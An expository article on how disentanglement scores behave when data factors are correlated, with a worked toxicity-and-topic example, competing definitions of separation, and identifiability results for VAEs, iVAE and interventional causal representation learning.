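# Evaluating disentangled representations when the underlying factors are correlated in the data

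## Background: factors, codes and data in which factors occur together

A disentangled representation is a numerical description of data in which each underlying property has its own part. For a photograph of a fruit, the properties might be type, colour and size. For an online comment, they might be the topic and whether the comment is toxic, meaning abusive or hateful. Such a representation lets a person inspect or change one property without disturbing the rest, and machine learning researchers have built numerical scores to check whether a system has produced one. Most of these scores come from work on data in which the properties vary independently of each other. In data from outside the laboratory, the properties are often correlated. A yellow fruit is more likely to be a banana than a strawberry, and some topics attract more abuse than others. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) showed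 in *Who Guards the Guardians?* that, on such data, the common scores can rate a bad representation highly and a good one poorly. They tested the scores on artificial encoders whose quality they knew in advance.

### From factors to codes

A factor is a property that underlies the data and can take different values. Researchers who work with text more often call factors concepts. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual model of how data arise, in which each factor first takes a value and those values then generate an observation, such as an image or a text. An encoder is a function that takes an observation and returns a list of numbers, called the representation, in which each number is a code.

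Which properties count as factors depends on the task. Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, distinguish factors from nuisances, which affect the observation but are irrelevant to what the user wants to know. If the task is to describe fruit, the shadow on the table is a nuisance.

Evaluating an encoder normally requires observations whose factor values are known. The evaluator runs the encoder on them and compares the table of codes with the table of factor values to see whether each code follows one factor. *Measuring Disentanglement* (Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues, 2020) surveys such scores and notes that very few work without known factor values. Locatello and colleagues point out that no formal definition of disentanglement is generally accepted, but the working idea is that a representation is disentangled if each code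 is a function of only one factor, and entangled if at least one code mixes several. The order and units of the codes don't matter, so a code equal to twice the temperature is as good as one equal to the temperature.

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced the method behind most encoders in this literature, the variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE couples two neural networks. The encoder turns an observation $x$ into a probability distribution $q(z|x)$ over the codes $z$, and a decoder turns codes back into a distribution $p(x|z)$ over observations; Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, describe the first as an approximate inverse of the second. The designer also fixes a prior $p(z)$, usually a bell curve for each code with no dependence between codes. Training then maximises, on average over the data,

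$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)).$$

The first term is high when the decoder can rebuild the observation from the codes. The second subtracts a penalty for the distance between the encoder's distribution and the prior. Neither term ties a particular code to a particular factor, so researchers have modified the objective. The β-VAE multiplies the penalty by a number above one, while the FactorVAE and the β-TCVAE penalise dependence between the codes directly. These variants push the codes towards independence, which is a questionable aim if the factors are dependent.

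### Entropy, mutual information and probes

Two quantities from information theory make "dependent" precise. Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is, in bits:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.469 bits, since its outcome is easier to guess. Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about one variable that comes from learning another,

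$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X|Y),$$

where $H(X|Y)$ is the average entropy that remains in $X$ once $Y$ is known. It is the same in both directions, and it is zero exactly when the two variables are independent.

Linear correlation can miss dependence that mutual information detects. Let $X$ be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and let $Y = X^2$. Their linear correlation is zero, but $X$ determines $Y$, and their mutual information is 0.918 bits. In this field, "correlated" usually means any dependence, linear or not.

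Mutual information is hard to estimate directly when a representation has hundreds of codes, so evaluators often train a probe, a small classifier or regressor that predicts a factor from the codes or from a model's internal activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method for language models. The researcher leaves the model unchanged, collects its internal representations of labelled texts, trains the probe on them and reports the probe's accuracy. Training a probe amounts to estimating the mutual information between the representation and the factor.

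Belinkov stresses that high probe accuracy does not show whether the model uses the information, and that accuracy needs a baseline because probes can extract a fair amount of information even from random features. When factors are dependent, a probe for one factor can also succeed by using information about another factor that usually occurs with it.

### Where the dependence comes from

Carbonneau and colleagues distinguish conceptual from statistical independence. Fruit type and colour are conceptually independent because they are different ideas, but they are statistically dependent in a collection of fruit photographs, where the type largely determines the colour.

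Such dependence can come from direct causation. In Joshi and colleagues' example of an electric circuit, a thermostat makes the current depend on the surrounding temperature. Dependence can also come from a common cause. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with foot length and body height, which both vary with age and sex. A tall person with small feet is easy to imagine, but tall people in data mostly have long feet, and a system that learns from such data may represent both factors with a single code for overall size.

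Forensic scientists have measured this dependence because they estimate height from footprints. *Forensic stature estimation* (García-Mora, Regife-Fernández and colleagues, 2025) reviewed seven studies and reported linear correlations from about 0.6 to 0.88. *Stature estimation from footprint measurements in Bangladeshi adults* (Asadujjaman, Rashid and colleagues, 2020) shows how sex contributes to the correlation. The length of the right footprint from the heel to the second toe had a correlation with height of 0.547 among 115 men, 0.506 among 129 women and 0.792 in the two groups combined. The combined correlation is higher because the men were on average 13 cm taller than the women and had footprints 2 cm longer.

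Age has the same effect. *A Cross-Sectional Study of Foot Growth and Its Correlation with Anthropometric Parameters* (González-Elena, Fernández-Espejo and colleagues, 2021) reports that, among the Spanish schoolchildren measured, three-year-old boys averaged 100 cm in height and 17.7 cm in foot length, while twelve-year-old boys averaged 151 cm and 25.0 cm. A sample that spans childhood will therefore show a strong correlation between height and foot length, even if the two are only loosely related at any given age.

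The strength of a dependence thus depends partly on who or what is in the sample. In the Bangladeshi data, the same two factors have a correlation of about 0.5 or about 0.8, depending on whether the analyst separates the sexes.

Selective sampling can also make independent factors dependent in the data. If a research team collects toxic comments from a political forum and harmless ones from a recipe site, toxicity and topic will be almost perfectly correlated in its data, whatever their relation elsewhere. Träuble and colleagues deliberately created a similar dependence. They took image collections that included every combination of factors and drew training images mostly from combinations near a line, so that, for example, larger objects tended to appear at larger viewing angles. A single parameter set how closely the sample followed the line.

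Finally, a deterministic law can tie factors together outright, as Ohm's law fixes the voltage once current and resistance are given.

### The standard image benchmarks

The data sets that researchers usually use to test disentanglement are designed so that their factors are uncorrelated. The best known is *dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017), a collection of small black-and-white images that each show a single shape. It contains every combination of its factor values exactly once: 3 shapes, 6 sizes, 40 orientations, and 32 positions along each axis, which makes 737,280 images. Colour is officially a sixth factor, but it has only one value, white. Shapes3D (Burgess and Kim, 2018, *3D Shapes Dataset*) follows the same design with rendered scenes, combining 10 floor colours, 10 wall colours, 10 object colours, 8 sizes, 4 shapes and 15 viewing angles to make 480,000 images.

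*On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (2019) introduced MPI3D, a data set of real photographs that includes every combination of its factors. A robotic arm inside a closed box held printed objects in front of three cameras while the researchers varied seven factors: the object's colour, shape and size, the camera height, the background colour, and the positions of two joints of the arm. The data set contains over a million photographs and comes with two simulated versions of the same size.

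In such a full grid, each value of one factor appears equally often with each value of every other factor. The factors of a randomly drawn image are therefore independent, so the mutual information between any two is zero. This makes evaluation much easier, because a code that depends only on object size carries no information about colour. If a code meant to capture size does contain information about colour, that is a sign of mixing.

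Matthey and colleagues call dSprites a unit test, the programmer's term for a check on one component in isolation. A full grid is a sensible choice for that purpose, but people go wrong when they treat the result as a forecast for other kinds of data. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) still tests its new training method mainly on data with independent factors, with correlated versions of Shapes3D in an appendix.

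### A running example: toxicity and topic

As an example of an uneven grid, suppose 1,000 texts are labelled for toxicity and topic. Toxicity, $A$, is 1 if a text is toxic and 0 if it isn't. Topic, $B$, is 1 for politics and 0 for cooking. Half the texts are toxic and half are political, so both factors are balanced, but the two labels agree in 90% of cases. There are 450 toxic political texts, 450 harmless cooking texts, 50 toxic cooking texts and 50 harmless political texts.

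The covariance of topic and toxicity is $0.45 - 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.2$ and each factor has a variance of 0.25, so their linear correlation is $0.2 / 0.25 = 0.8$. Toxicity alone has an entropy of 1 bit. Once the topic is known, toxicity has the same entropy as the 90% coin, 0.469 bits. The mutual information is therefore $1 - 0.469 = 0.531$ bits, which means that knowing the topic removes a little over half of the uncertainty about toxicity.

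Three example encoders each return two codes. The separate encoder returns toxicity and topic, $(A, B)$. The mixed encoder returns toxicity and whether the two factors differ. The shortcut encoder returns topic twice, $(B, B)$, although its designer believes the first code is toxicity.

| Kind of text | Number | Separate | Mixed | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, politics | 450 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
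| Harmless, cooking | 450 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Toxic, cooking | 50 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Harmless, politics | 50 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |

The codes are exact functions of the factors, without noise or training. Joshi and colleagues build their test encoders the same way, so that any error in the evaluation must come from the score.

A sound evaluation should find no fault with the separate encoder, since each code follows one factor and no factor is missing. Yet its first code, which follows toxicity, carries 0.531 bits about the topic because toxicity itself does. In Almudévar and Ortega's example of the same point, a code that records only a banana's shape still makes yellow the best guess for its colour. On the full grid, information about a second factor proved that a code mixed factors, but it does not when the factors are correlated.

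The mixed encoder also keeps all the information about both factors, since the topic can be recovered by flipping the first code whenever the second is 1. But the second code changes when either factor changes alone, so the evaluation should show that the representation is entangled even though no information is lost. The entanglement may be hard to notice because the second code is 1 for 10% of the toxic texts, 10% of the harmless ones, and 10% of the texts on each topic. By itself, it therefore has zero mutual information with either factor. The two codes are also independent of each other, unlike those of the separate encoder.

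An evaluation of the shortcut encoder should conclude that both codes represent topic and neither represents toxicity. Each code depends on a single factor, so the encoder meets the bare definition of disentangled, and an evaluator who checks only for mixing will find nothing wrong. Checking whether the first code predicts toxicity isn't enough either, because the code is right for 900 of the 1,000 texts and carries 0.531 bits about toxicity. The separate encoder's toxicity code carries the same amount of information about topic, and there it is not a fault. The two encoders give identical output on those 900 texts, so only the 50 toxic cooking texts and the 50 harmless political ones can reveal the shortcut. On a balanced test set, with 250 texts of each kind, the shortcut encoder's first code would match toxicity only half the time.

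## Deciding what counts as separate when factors are dependent

We judged the three example encoders by their formulas. To judge a trained encoder, an evaluator needs a definition of separation that the separate encoder meets and the mixed and shortcut encoders do not. Researchers have proposed several definitions, and dependence between factors affects each of them differently.

### Independent codes

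Statistical independence between codes, which methods such as FactorVAE encourage, is an unreliable test of separation when the factors are dependent. In the running example, it gives the wrong result for two of the three encoders. The separate encoder wrongly fails because its codes share the 0.531 bits of information that toxicity and topic share, while the mixed encoder wrongly passes because its codes share no information. The shortcut encoder correctly fails because its two codes are identical.

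A better encoder could not avoid the problem. Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021) prove in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* that if two factors share information and their codes are independent, at least one code must lose information about its factor. If one code determined toxicity and the other determined topic, the codes would have to share at least 0.531 bits of information. In the mixed encoder, only the second code loses information, and on its own it carries none about topic.

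Łazęcka and Szczurek (2026), in *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning*, derive formulas for the highest correlation that each linear code can have with its own factor under different constraints. Applied to the running example, the formulas give 1 without constraints, 0.894 if the codes must be uncorrelated with each other, and only 0.6 if each code must be uncorrelated with the other factor. Under the last constraint, the toxicity code is still a mixture of the two factors, even though it is uncorrelated with topic. With both factors scaled to mean zero and variance one, it equals toxicity minus 0.8 times topic.

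### One factor per code

Träuble and colleagues define disentanglement without using probabilities. They call a representation disentangled if its Jacobian, the table of rates at which each code changes with each factor, is diagonal up to reordering. Each code then responds to exactly one factor, and each factor has its own code. Binary factors have no rates of change, so the equivalent test is to flip one factor while holding the other fixed.

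| Factors whose flip changes the code | Separate | Mixed | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| First code | toxicity | toxicity | topic |
| Second code | topic | toxicity and topic | topic |

The separate encoder passes. The mixed encoder fails because its second code responds to both factors, and the shortcut encoder fails because neither code responds to toxicity.

Under the bare definition, the shortcut encoder would count as disentangled. Zhang and Sugiyama (2023), in *A Category-theoretical Meta-analysis of Definitions of Disentanglement*, therefore argue for two defining properties. Modularity means that each code depends only on its own factor, and explicitness means that the factors can be recovered from the codes. An encoder that always returns the same value is modular but useless, because the factors can't be recovered from it. One that rotates the factors into each other loses no information,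 but it isn't modular because it mixes all the factors. An encoder with both properties lets a user read each factor from its own code.

This definition concerns only the function from factors to codes, so dependence in the data cannot change whether a representation counts as disentangled. In *Mechanistic Independence*, Matthes, Han and Shen (2025) similarly characterise the factors themselves by how they act on the observation rather than by how they are distributed. The definition is hard to apply in practice because an evaluator has to see what the encoder does when one factor changes alone, and strongly correlated data contain few such cases.

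### Conditional invariance

Almudévar and Ortega also use probabilities, but they condition on the factor that a code should represent. For example, a toxicity code should carry no information about topic beyond what toxicity provides. They state four properties for a code $Z_j$ meant to describe a factor $Y_i$. Below, $\tilde{Y}_i$ stands for the other factors, $\tilde{Z}_j$ for the other codes, $Z$ for all the codes, $N$ for the nuisances and $X$ for the observation.

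- Factors-invariance, $I(Z_j;\tilde{Y}_i\,|\,Y_i)=0$: given its own factor, the code carries no information about the others.
- Nuisances-invariance, $I(Z_j;N\,|\,Y_i)=0$: given its own factor, the code carries no information about nuisances.
- Representations-invariance, $I(Y_i;\tilde{Z}_j\,|\,Z_j)=0$: given this code, the other codes add nothing about the factor.
- Explicitness, $I(Y_i;X\,|\,Z)=0$: given all the codes, the observation adds nothing about the factor.

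Almudévar and Ortega later combine the first pair into a score called minimality and the second pair into one called sufficiency. The running example has no nuisances, so there are three quantities to compute. Each cell below gives the violation in bits, first for toxicity and its intended code, then for topic and its intended code.

| Property | Separate | Mixed | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factors-invariance | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0.469 | 0.469 and 0 |
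| Representations-invariance | 0 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Explicitness | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.469 and 0 |

Conditioning shows the entanglement in the mixed encoder's second code. Among political texts, that code is 1 exactly when the text is harmless, so it removes all 0.469 bits of uncertainty about toxicity that remain once the topic is known. The result for the shortcut encoder depends on which factor the evaluator assigns to its first code. If the evaluator assigns the factor that the code matches best, which is topic, the encoder no longer violates factors-invariance, and only explicitness shows that toxicity is missing.

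Representations-invariance needs some care when a factor doesn't fit naturally into one number. An angle stored as a sine and a cosine fails if each number counts as a separate code, even though no factors are mixed. Almudévar and Ortega avoid this by letting a group of numbers count as one code.

Conditional invariance also depends on how finely the labels divide a factor. Hu and Chen (2026), in *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations*, give the example of a system that recognises walking and running. The label "walking" covers both strolls and brisk walks, and one user may almost never walk briskly. A good activity code records pace, because a brisk walk is easy to confuse with a run. But among examples labelled "walking", pace carries information about the user, so the code violates factors-invariance. Hu and Chen therefore condition on the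 finer categories, which they estimate by clustering because data sets seldom label them. A toxicity code that distinguished threats from insults would have the same problem if threats were more common in political texts.

### Responses to interventions

In *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2018) define separation by what happens when someone sets a factor to a value. They allow factors to share a common cause but assume that no factor causes another. Under this definition, a code should stay the same when someone holds its own factor fixed and changes the others.

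Setting a factor to a value is different from selecting data that already has that value. The separate encoder's toxicity code does not respond to topic, even though it averages 0.9 on political texts and 0.1 on cooking texts. If an editor rewrote every text to be about politics without changing its tone, the code would average 0.5, the same as if the editor had made every text about cooking.

An evaluator can estimate these averages without an editor, provided the causal assumption holds and every combination of factors occurs in the data. The evaluator averages the code separately over toxic and harmless political texts, then weights the two results by how common toxic and harmless texts are overall. For the toxicity code this gives $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.5$. The same calculation for the shortcut encoder's first code gives 1 for politics and 0 for cooking, so that code responds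 fully to the wrong factor. The mixed encoder also fails, because its second code drops from 1 to 0 when a harmless political text becomes toxic.

*Desiderata for Representation Learning* (2021) uses the same causal definition, under which features can be correlated and still disentangled. It connects this definition to factorised support, the condition that every combination of factor values can occur.

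If one factor causes another, changing the first can also change an accurate code for the second. In the thermostat circuit, changing the temperature also changes the current and any accurate code for it. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, cover this case by defining a code as exclusively measuring a factor if that factor is its only direct cause. To test this, they check whether the code is independent of each factor given all the others. A code for the current passes because, among cases with the same current, it carries no information about temperature.

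### Whether a score should change with the correlation

Researchers also disagree about whether an encoder's score should change when only the data change. Joshi and colleagues require the score to depend only on the encoder, not on how correlated the factors are. Almudévar and Ortega expect the score of an encoder that partly mixes the factors to rise as the factors become more dependent. Both want an encoder that separates the factors perfectly to get the maximum score on any data, so they disagree only about encoders that mix factors.

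Almudévar and Ortega have in mind codes that mix a factor with smaller amounts of the others. If a code for fruit shape also records some colour, and colour nearly always follows shape, then almost everything in the code is still information about shape. In the running example, the code $2A + B$ records both toxicity and topic in full, and flipping the topic always changes it by 1. On balanced data the code carries 2 bits, and toxicity accounts for 1 of them, or 50%. When the labels agree in 90% of texts, the code carries only 1.469 bits and toxicity accounts for 68% of that information. At 99% agreement, toxicity's share is 93%.

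These percentages describe what the code contains on a particular population, while the constant response to a flip describes the encoder. The percentages are reasonable to measure if the encoder will only be used on data with the same dependence, because the mixing will then seldom matter. Joshi and colleagues' requirement is the right one for comparing encoders scored on different data sets, checking a theorem about which factors an encoder recovers, or predicting what happens when the correlation changes. An evaluator who used the 93% for any of these would badly overrate the code.

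The expected rise also doesn't occur for every encoder. The mixed encoder's second code carries no information about topic at any level of agreement, so its share stays at zero. In their experiments with trained encoders, Almudévar and Ortega do ask for a kind of stability: a score should agree equally well with performance on later tasks at every level of dependence. A score can meet this condition even if it rises for all encoders together, as long as the ranking of encoders remains informative.

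### Reasons for and against separating correlated factors

Factors that nearly always go together, as toxicity and topic might, can still be worth encoding separately, and Träuble and colleagues give three reasons. Separate codes should keep their meaning when the correlation changes, for example when a model trained on people of one age group is applied to another. They also let a user vary one factor alone, such as foot length without height. Finally, in decisions that must be fair with respect to a protected attribute, a code that mixes in that attribute can carry a bias from the training data into the decision.

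Funke and colleagues measured the benefits and drawbacks in a regression with noisy observations of two factors whose correlation was 0.8. They compared ordinary regression with versions that forced the codes to be independent, either unconditionally or conditionally on each factor.

| Variance explained | Correlation still 0.8 | Correlation gone |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 91.9% | 87.6% |
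| Independent codes | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| Conditionally independent codes | 90.9% | 90.9% |

Ordinary regression uses each factor to correct for noise in the other. This makes its predictions slightly better while the factors remain correlated, but worsens them by a larger amount once the correlation is gone. Predictions for rare combinations of factors can be less accurate even if the data never change. Funke and colleagues tested this on celebrity photographs in which most men smiled and most women did not. An ordinary classifier failed on 49% of the unsmiling men, compared with 25% for the conditional version.

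The one-point advantage of ordinary regression on unchanged data is a reason to use a correlation that is stable. Funke and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires knowing in advance which correlations to disregard. Some tasks don't need separation. Yao and colleagues point out that an analyst who only wants to adjust for several confounding variables can leave them mixed together, as long as no information is lost.

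Träuble and colleagues describe a further problem for generative models. They prove that a VAE with an independent prior can match the data only if its codes are entangled. If the codes are perfectly separate, the VAE will generate combinations of factors at the wrong rates. In the running example, a quarter of its texts would be toxic texts about cooking, compared with 5% of the data. The conflict comes from the independent prior, so a model whose prior included the correlation could keep the codes separate and still generate the combinations at the right rates.

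### When a law ties the factors together

All of these definitions take the list of factors as given. Joshi and colleagues use a circuit with a resistor to show that the list itself can be open to choice. The candidate factors are temperature $T$, resistance $R$, current $I$ and voltage $V$, and two laws connect them:

$$R = R_0\,(1+\alpha(T-T_0)), \qquad V = IR.$$

Here $R_0$ is the resistance at a reference temperature $T_0$, and $\alpha$ is a property of the material. Joshi and colleagues define the effective dimensionality as $d_{\text{eff}} = d - k$, where $d$ is the number of factors and $k$ is the number of independent constraints. For the circuit, $d_{\text{eff}} = 4 - 2 = 2$. A thermostat that only correlates temperature with current would not reduce $d_{\text{eff}}$, because each could still vary somewhat while the other stayed fixed.

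An encoder that returns only temperature and current therefore loses no information, since resistance and voltage can be calculated from them using the laws. Any other pair would also be enough, except temperature and resistance, which determine each other. A code for voltage counts as separate if voltage is on the list of factors, but as a mixture of two factors if the list contains only current and resistance.

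The tests fail too. Nobody can change the voltage while holding both current and resistance fixed. Conditioning on all the other factors leaves the remaining one unable to vary, so Yao and colleagues' test would find no direct cause for any code. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the right level of description depends on the task and cannot be determined from the representation alone.

The running example is close to this situation. Without the 100 texts on which the labels disagree, toxicity and topic would be the same variable in the data, and the effective dimensionality would be one.

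## Checking whether dependent factors can be recovered from the data

The definitions so far apply to an encoder that is already trained. An evaluator should also check whether the training data could have singled out the right encoder. If an encoder that separates the factors and one that mixes them explain the data equally well, the data doesn't favour the first, and a good score for one trained model may not recur with another random seed.

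### Classes of solutions

Factors are identifiable if the data determine them up to a stated class of harmless changes. Joshi and colleagues write $g$ for the generator, the function that turns factors into an observation, and $f$ for the encoder. The composition $h = f \circ g$ maps factors to codes. The encoder identifies the factors up to a class $\mathcal{G}$ if $h$ belongs to $\mathcal{G}$. They list three standard classes, shown here for temperature $T$ and current $I$.

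| Class | What each code is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering and rescaling | one factor times a constant | $(-3I,\ 2T)$ |
| Elementwise | a smooth invertible function of one factor | $(e^I,\ \tanh T)$ |
| Affine | a weighted sum of the factors plus a constant | $(T+I,\ T-I)$ |

An affine solution is explicit but may not be modular. All three classes assume that there are as many codes as factors. For larger representations, Joshi and colleagues check whether some subset of the codes recovers the factors and ignore the rest.

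### Why unlabelled data are not enough

The best-known negative result concerns independent factors. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that for two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many invertible functions mix every factor into every code without changing the joint distribution.

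Their proof constructs such functions. It replaces each factor with its percentile, which is uniform between 0 and 1, and then replaces the percentile with the matching value of a standard Gaussian. Independent standard Gaussian variables form a round cloud, so rotating them doesn't change their joint distribution. The proof applies a rotation that mixes all the variables, then undoes the two replacements.

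For example, if two factors are uniform between 0 and 1 and the rotation is 45 degrees, the factor values (0.5, 0.5) do not change. The values (0.9, 0.5) become the Gaussian values (1.28, 0), which rotate to (0.91, 0.91) and map back to (0.82, 0.82). The two cases differ only in the first factor, but both codes change.

If a second generator undoes this mixing and then applies the original generator, it produces the same observations from the mixed codes as the original does from the factors. A method given only the observations cannot determine which generator produced them, so any representation it returns must be entangled with respect to the factors, the mixed codes, or both.

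This rules out a general guarantee, but a method can still succeed on particular data, because the structure of real data and network architectures may favour the right solution. Locatello and colleagues checked for this in more than 12,000 models trained on seven data sets. Random seeds and settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without labels. Their theorem covers only independent factors, though they expected a similar one to hold for dependent factors.

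### Why an independent prior favours mixing

When the factors are independent, a model that represents each factor separately fits the data as well as infinitely many models that mix them. When the factors are correlated but the model's prior is independent, the separate model fits worse than mixed ones, as Träuble and colleagues' result on VAEs implies. Their proof compares the true distribution of the factors with the distribution that a separate model generates.

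Let $p^*(c)$ be the true distribution of the factors. If each code corresponds to exactly one factor, independent codes imply independent factors, so a separate model generates factors from some distribution $p_\theta(c)$ in which they are independent. That distribution cannot equal $p^*(c)$. Träuble and colleagues assume that the learned decoder first turns codes into factors and then produces observations exactly as the true generator does. If each observation also determines its factors, the misfit on observations equals the misfit on factors:

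$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x)) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*(c)\,\|\,p_\theta(c)) > 0.$$

A mixed model can fit the data perfectly if it uses a smooth invertible map that turns the correlated factors into codes with the prior's distribution. The proposition assumes that such a map exists.

The proposition is about continuous factors, but the same thing happens in the running example. The best separate model with an independent prior has a misfit of 0.531 bits per text, which is the mutual information between toxicity and topic. The mixed encoder's codes are independent, so a model with an independent prior can use them to generate all four kinds of text at the right rates. Training for the best fit therefore favours the mixed encoder.

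### Two correlated Gaussian factors

Height and foot length give a continuous example. Let $c_1$ be height and $c_2$ foot length, each scaled to mean zero and variance one, and suppose that they follow a joint Gaussian distribution with a correlation of 0.8. That is close to the 0.792 in the Bangladeshi sample. Both of the following pairs consist of two independent standard Gaussian codes:

$$\left(c_1,\ \frac{c_2-0.8\,c_1}{0.6}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \left(\frac{c_1+c_2}{\sqrt{3.6}},\ \frac{c_1-c_2}{\sqrt{0.4}}\right).$$

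The pair on the left keeps height and replaces foot length with how large a person's feet are for their height. The pair on the right describes overall size and the contrast between height and foot length. Rotating either pair by any angle gives another pair of independent codes, so there are infinitely many such pairs. None of them consists of height and foot length, because those two stay correlated however they are rescaled. A VAE with an independent prior could use any of these pairs and fit the data equally well.

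A prior with the right correlation would remove the bias against the separate solution, but it wouldn't identify the factors. For example, the codes $(5c_2-4c_1)/3$ and $(4c_2-5c_1)/3$ each have variance one and their correlation is 0.8, so they have the same joint distribution as height and foot length. Even an analyst who knew that distribution could not tell these mixtures from the real factors, and collecting data from more people would not help. To recover the factors, the analyst needs another kind of data or stronger assumptions about how the factors vary and produce the observations.

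### An auxiliary variable that explains the dependence

One option is to record an extra variable $u$, such as a class label or the time of an observation. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, build this into a model called iVAE. (ICA is independent component analysis, the older problem of recovering independent signals from mixtures of them.) The prior in iVAE depends on $u$ and treats the codes as independent once $u$ is known:

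$$p(z\,|\,u) = \prod_i p(z_i\,|\,u).$$

The factors may therefore be dependent in the data as a whole, but only if $u$ accounts for all of the dependence.

A case with two groups shows how $u$ helps. Suppose two Gaussian factors are independent within each group and both have variance 1 in group one. Any rotation of the factors gives codes that are also independent in that group. If the second factor has variance 4 in group two and the first still has variance 1, the codes from a 45-degree rotation have a covariance of −1.5 there, which shows that they mix the factors. Only rotations by a multiple of 90 degrees, which reorder the factors or flip their signs, keep the codes independent in both groups. If the groups differed only in their means, every rotation would keep the codes independent in both.

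The theorem extends this to nonlinear generators that are injective, meaning that different factor values never produce the same output. It also allows additive noise. Given $u$, each factor must follow a distribution from an exponential family, a broad class that includes the Gaussian, with $k$ parameters that can change with $u$. For $n$ factors, the data must include at least $nk+1$ values of $u$ at which those parameters differ in sufficiently varied ways. Comparing the log-density of one observation at different values of $u$ cancels the unknown generator's contribution and leaves $nk$ linear equations that relate the codes to the factors.

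When $k$ is at least 2, as it is for Gaussians whose mean and variance both change, each code is then a function of a single factor, given some further smoothness conditions. Khemakhem and colleagues also prove that when only the means of Gaussian factors change, the factors remain linearly mixed, as in the two-group case.

Sex would not be a suitable auxiliary variable for height and foot length. In the Bangladeshi data, the correlation is still about 0.5 within each sex. Sex also provides only two groups, and two factors whose means and variances both change across groups would need five. Grouping people more narrowly, by age and sex, would explain more of the dependence, but the theorem requires the groups to explain all of it.

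When the conditions hold, iVAE works well in simulation. Khemakhem and colleagues used five factors whose distributions changed over 40 time segments. They scored each method by its mean correlation coefficient (MCC), the average correlation between each factor and its matched code. iVAE scored above 0.95, while an ordinary VAE, a β-VAE and a β-TCVAE failed to recover the factors.

The theorem does not directly cover text. Khemakhem and colleagues originally claimed it held for discrete observations, but withdrew the claim after finding an error in the proof. Their experiments still suggest that recovery is possible with discrete observations.

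### Data sets with interventions

Interventions can make factors identifiable even when no auxiliary variable explains their dependence. A do-intervention fixes a factor at one value. A perfect intervention gives the factor a new distribution that does not depend on its causes. An imperfect intervention changes the factor's distribution but leaves it partly dependent on its causes.

*Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) first restricts the generator to a polynomial and gives the learner a decoder of the same degree. Suppose a single factor $z$ enters the observations through terms up to $z^2$. If the code were a quadratic function of $z$, the decoder's squared term would contain $z^4$, which the observations do not. The code must therefore be a linear function of $z$. By the same reasoning, the learner recovers several factors up to an affine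 map. The factors can be dependent, provided that their values fill a region with some volume and each observation contains enough measurements.

Next, suppose one data set holds a factor at a fixed value, and the learner is constrained to keep one of the codes constant on that data set. The code is a weighted sum of the factors, so it would vary if any other factor had a non-zero weight. The code must therefore be the fixed factor alone, up to scale and shift. One such data set per factor is enough to recover all of them, even if the fixed values are unknown.

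Ahuja and colleagues also allow the fixed value to come from selecting a subset of ordinary data in which one factor is constant, such as images with one background colour. A group of people who are all 170 cm tall would be enough to recover height, even in the Gaussian example. The mixture $(5c_2-4c_1)/3$ fails the test because it varies with foot length within the group. This works only if foot length varies among people of the same height. If a law related the two factors exactly, as in the circuit, their values would lie on a curve, which has no volume, and the theorem would not apply.

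In simulations with polynomial generators and six or ten factors, the codes had MCCs of 0.60 to 0.80 after the affine step. One do-intervention per factor raised the MCCs to between 0.95 and 1.00. With ten factors and a cubic generator, the theorem requires at least 286 measurements per observation. Recovery was nearly perfect with 200, so the requirement seems stricter than necessary.

For a generator that isn't a polynomial, one fixed value is not enough, because an encoder could separate the factors at that value and mix them everywhere else. Ahuja and colleagues proved that the factors can be approximately recovered when the data contain many fixed values of each factor. They tested this on images of two balls, where the factors were the balls' coordinates. With one fixed value per coordinate, the MCC was between 0.33 and 0.43. It rose to between 0.82 and 0.88 with seven values and did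 not improve with nine.

von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, allow any generator that is smooth and smoothly invertible. Their learner receives data sets that each follow a perfect intervention on one factor, without being told which factor. Two different interventions on every factor are enough, as long as the learner knows which data sets share a target.

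The proof compares the two data sets in a pair. Suppose an experimenter imposes a standard Gaussian distribution on height in one data set and shifts it up by one unit in the other. When an observation's density in the shifted data set is divided by its density in the other, the contributions of the generator and all other factors cancel, so the ratio depends only on height. Its logarithm is height minus one half. A candidate encoder must also represent the pair as a change to a single code, so the same ratio must depend on that code alone. The code is therefore an invertible function of height.

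When there are only two factors, a learner can recover them from one perfect intervention on each, plus data without interventions. The distributions must also satisfy a condition that rules out unlikely coincidences between them. von Kügelgen and colleagues simulated this case with 50 different generating processes. Only models with both the correct causal graph and the correct intervention targets recovered the factors almost perfectly. In most cases the correct model also fitted held-out data best, so an analyst can use the fit to choose among models.

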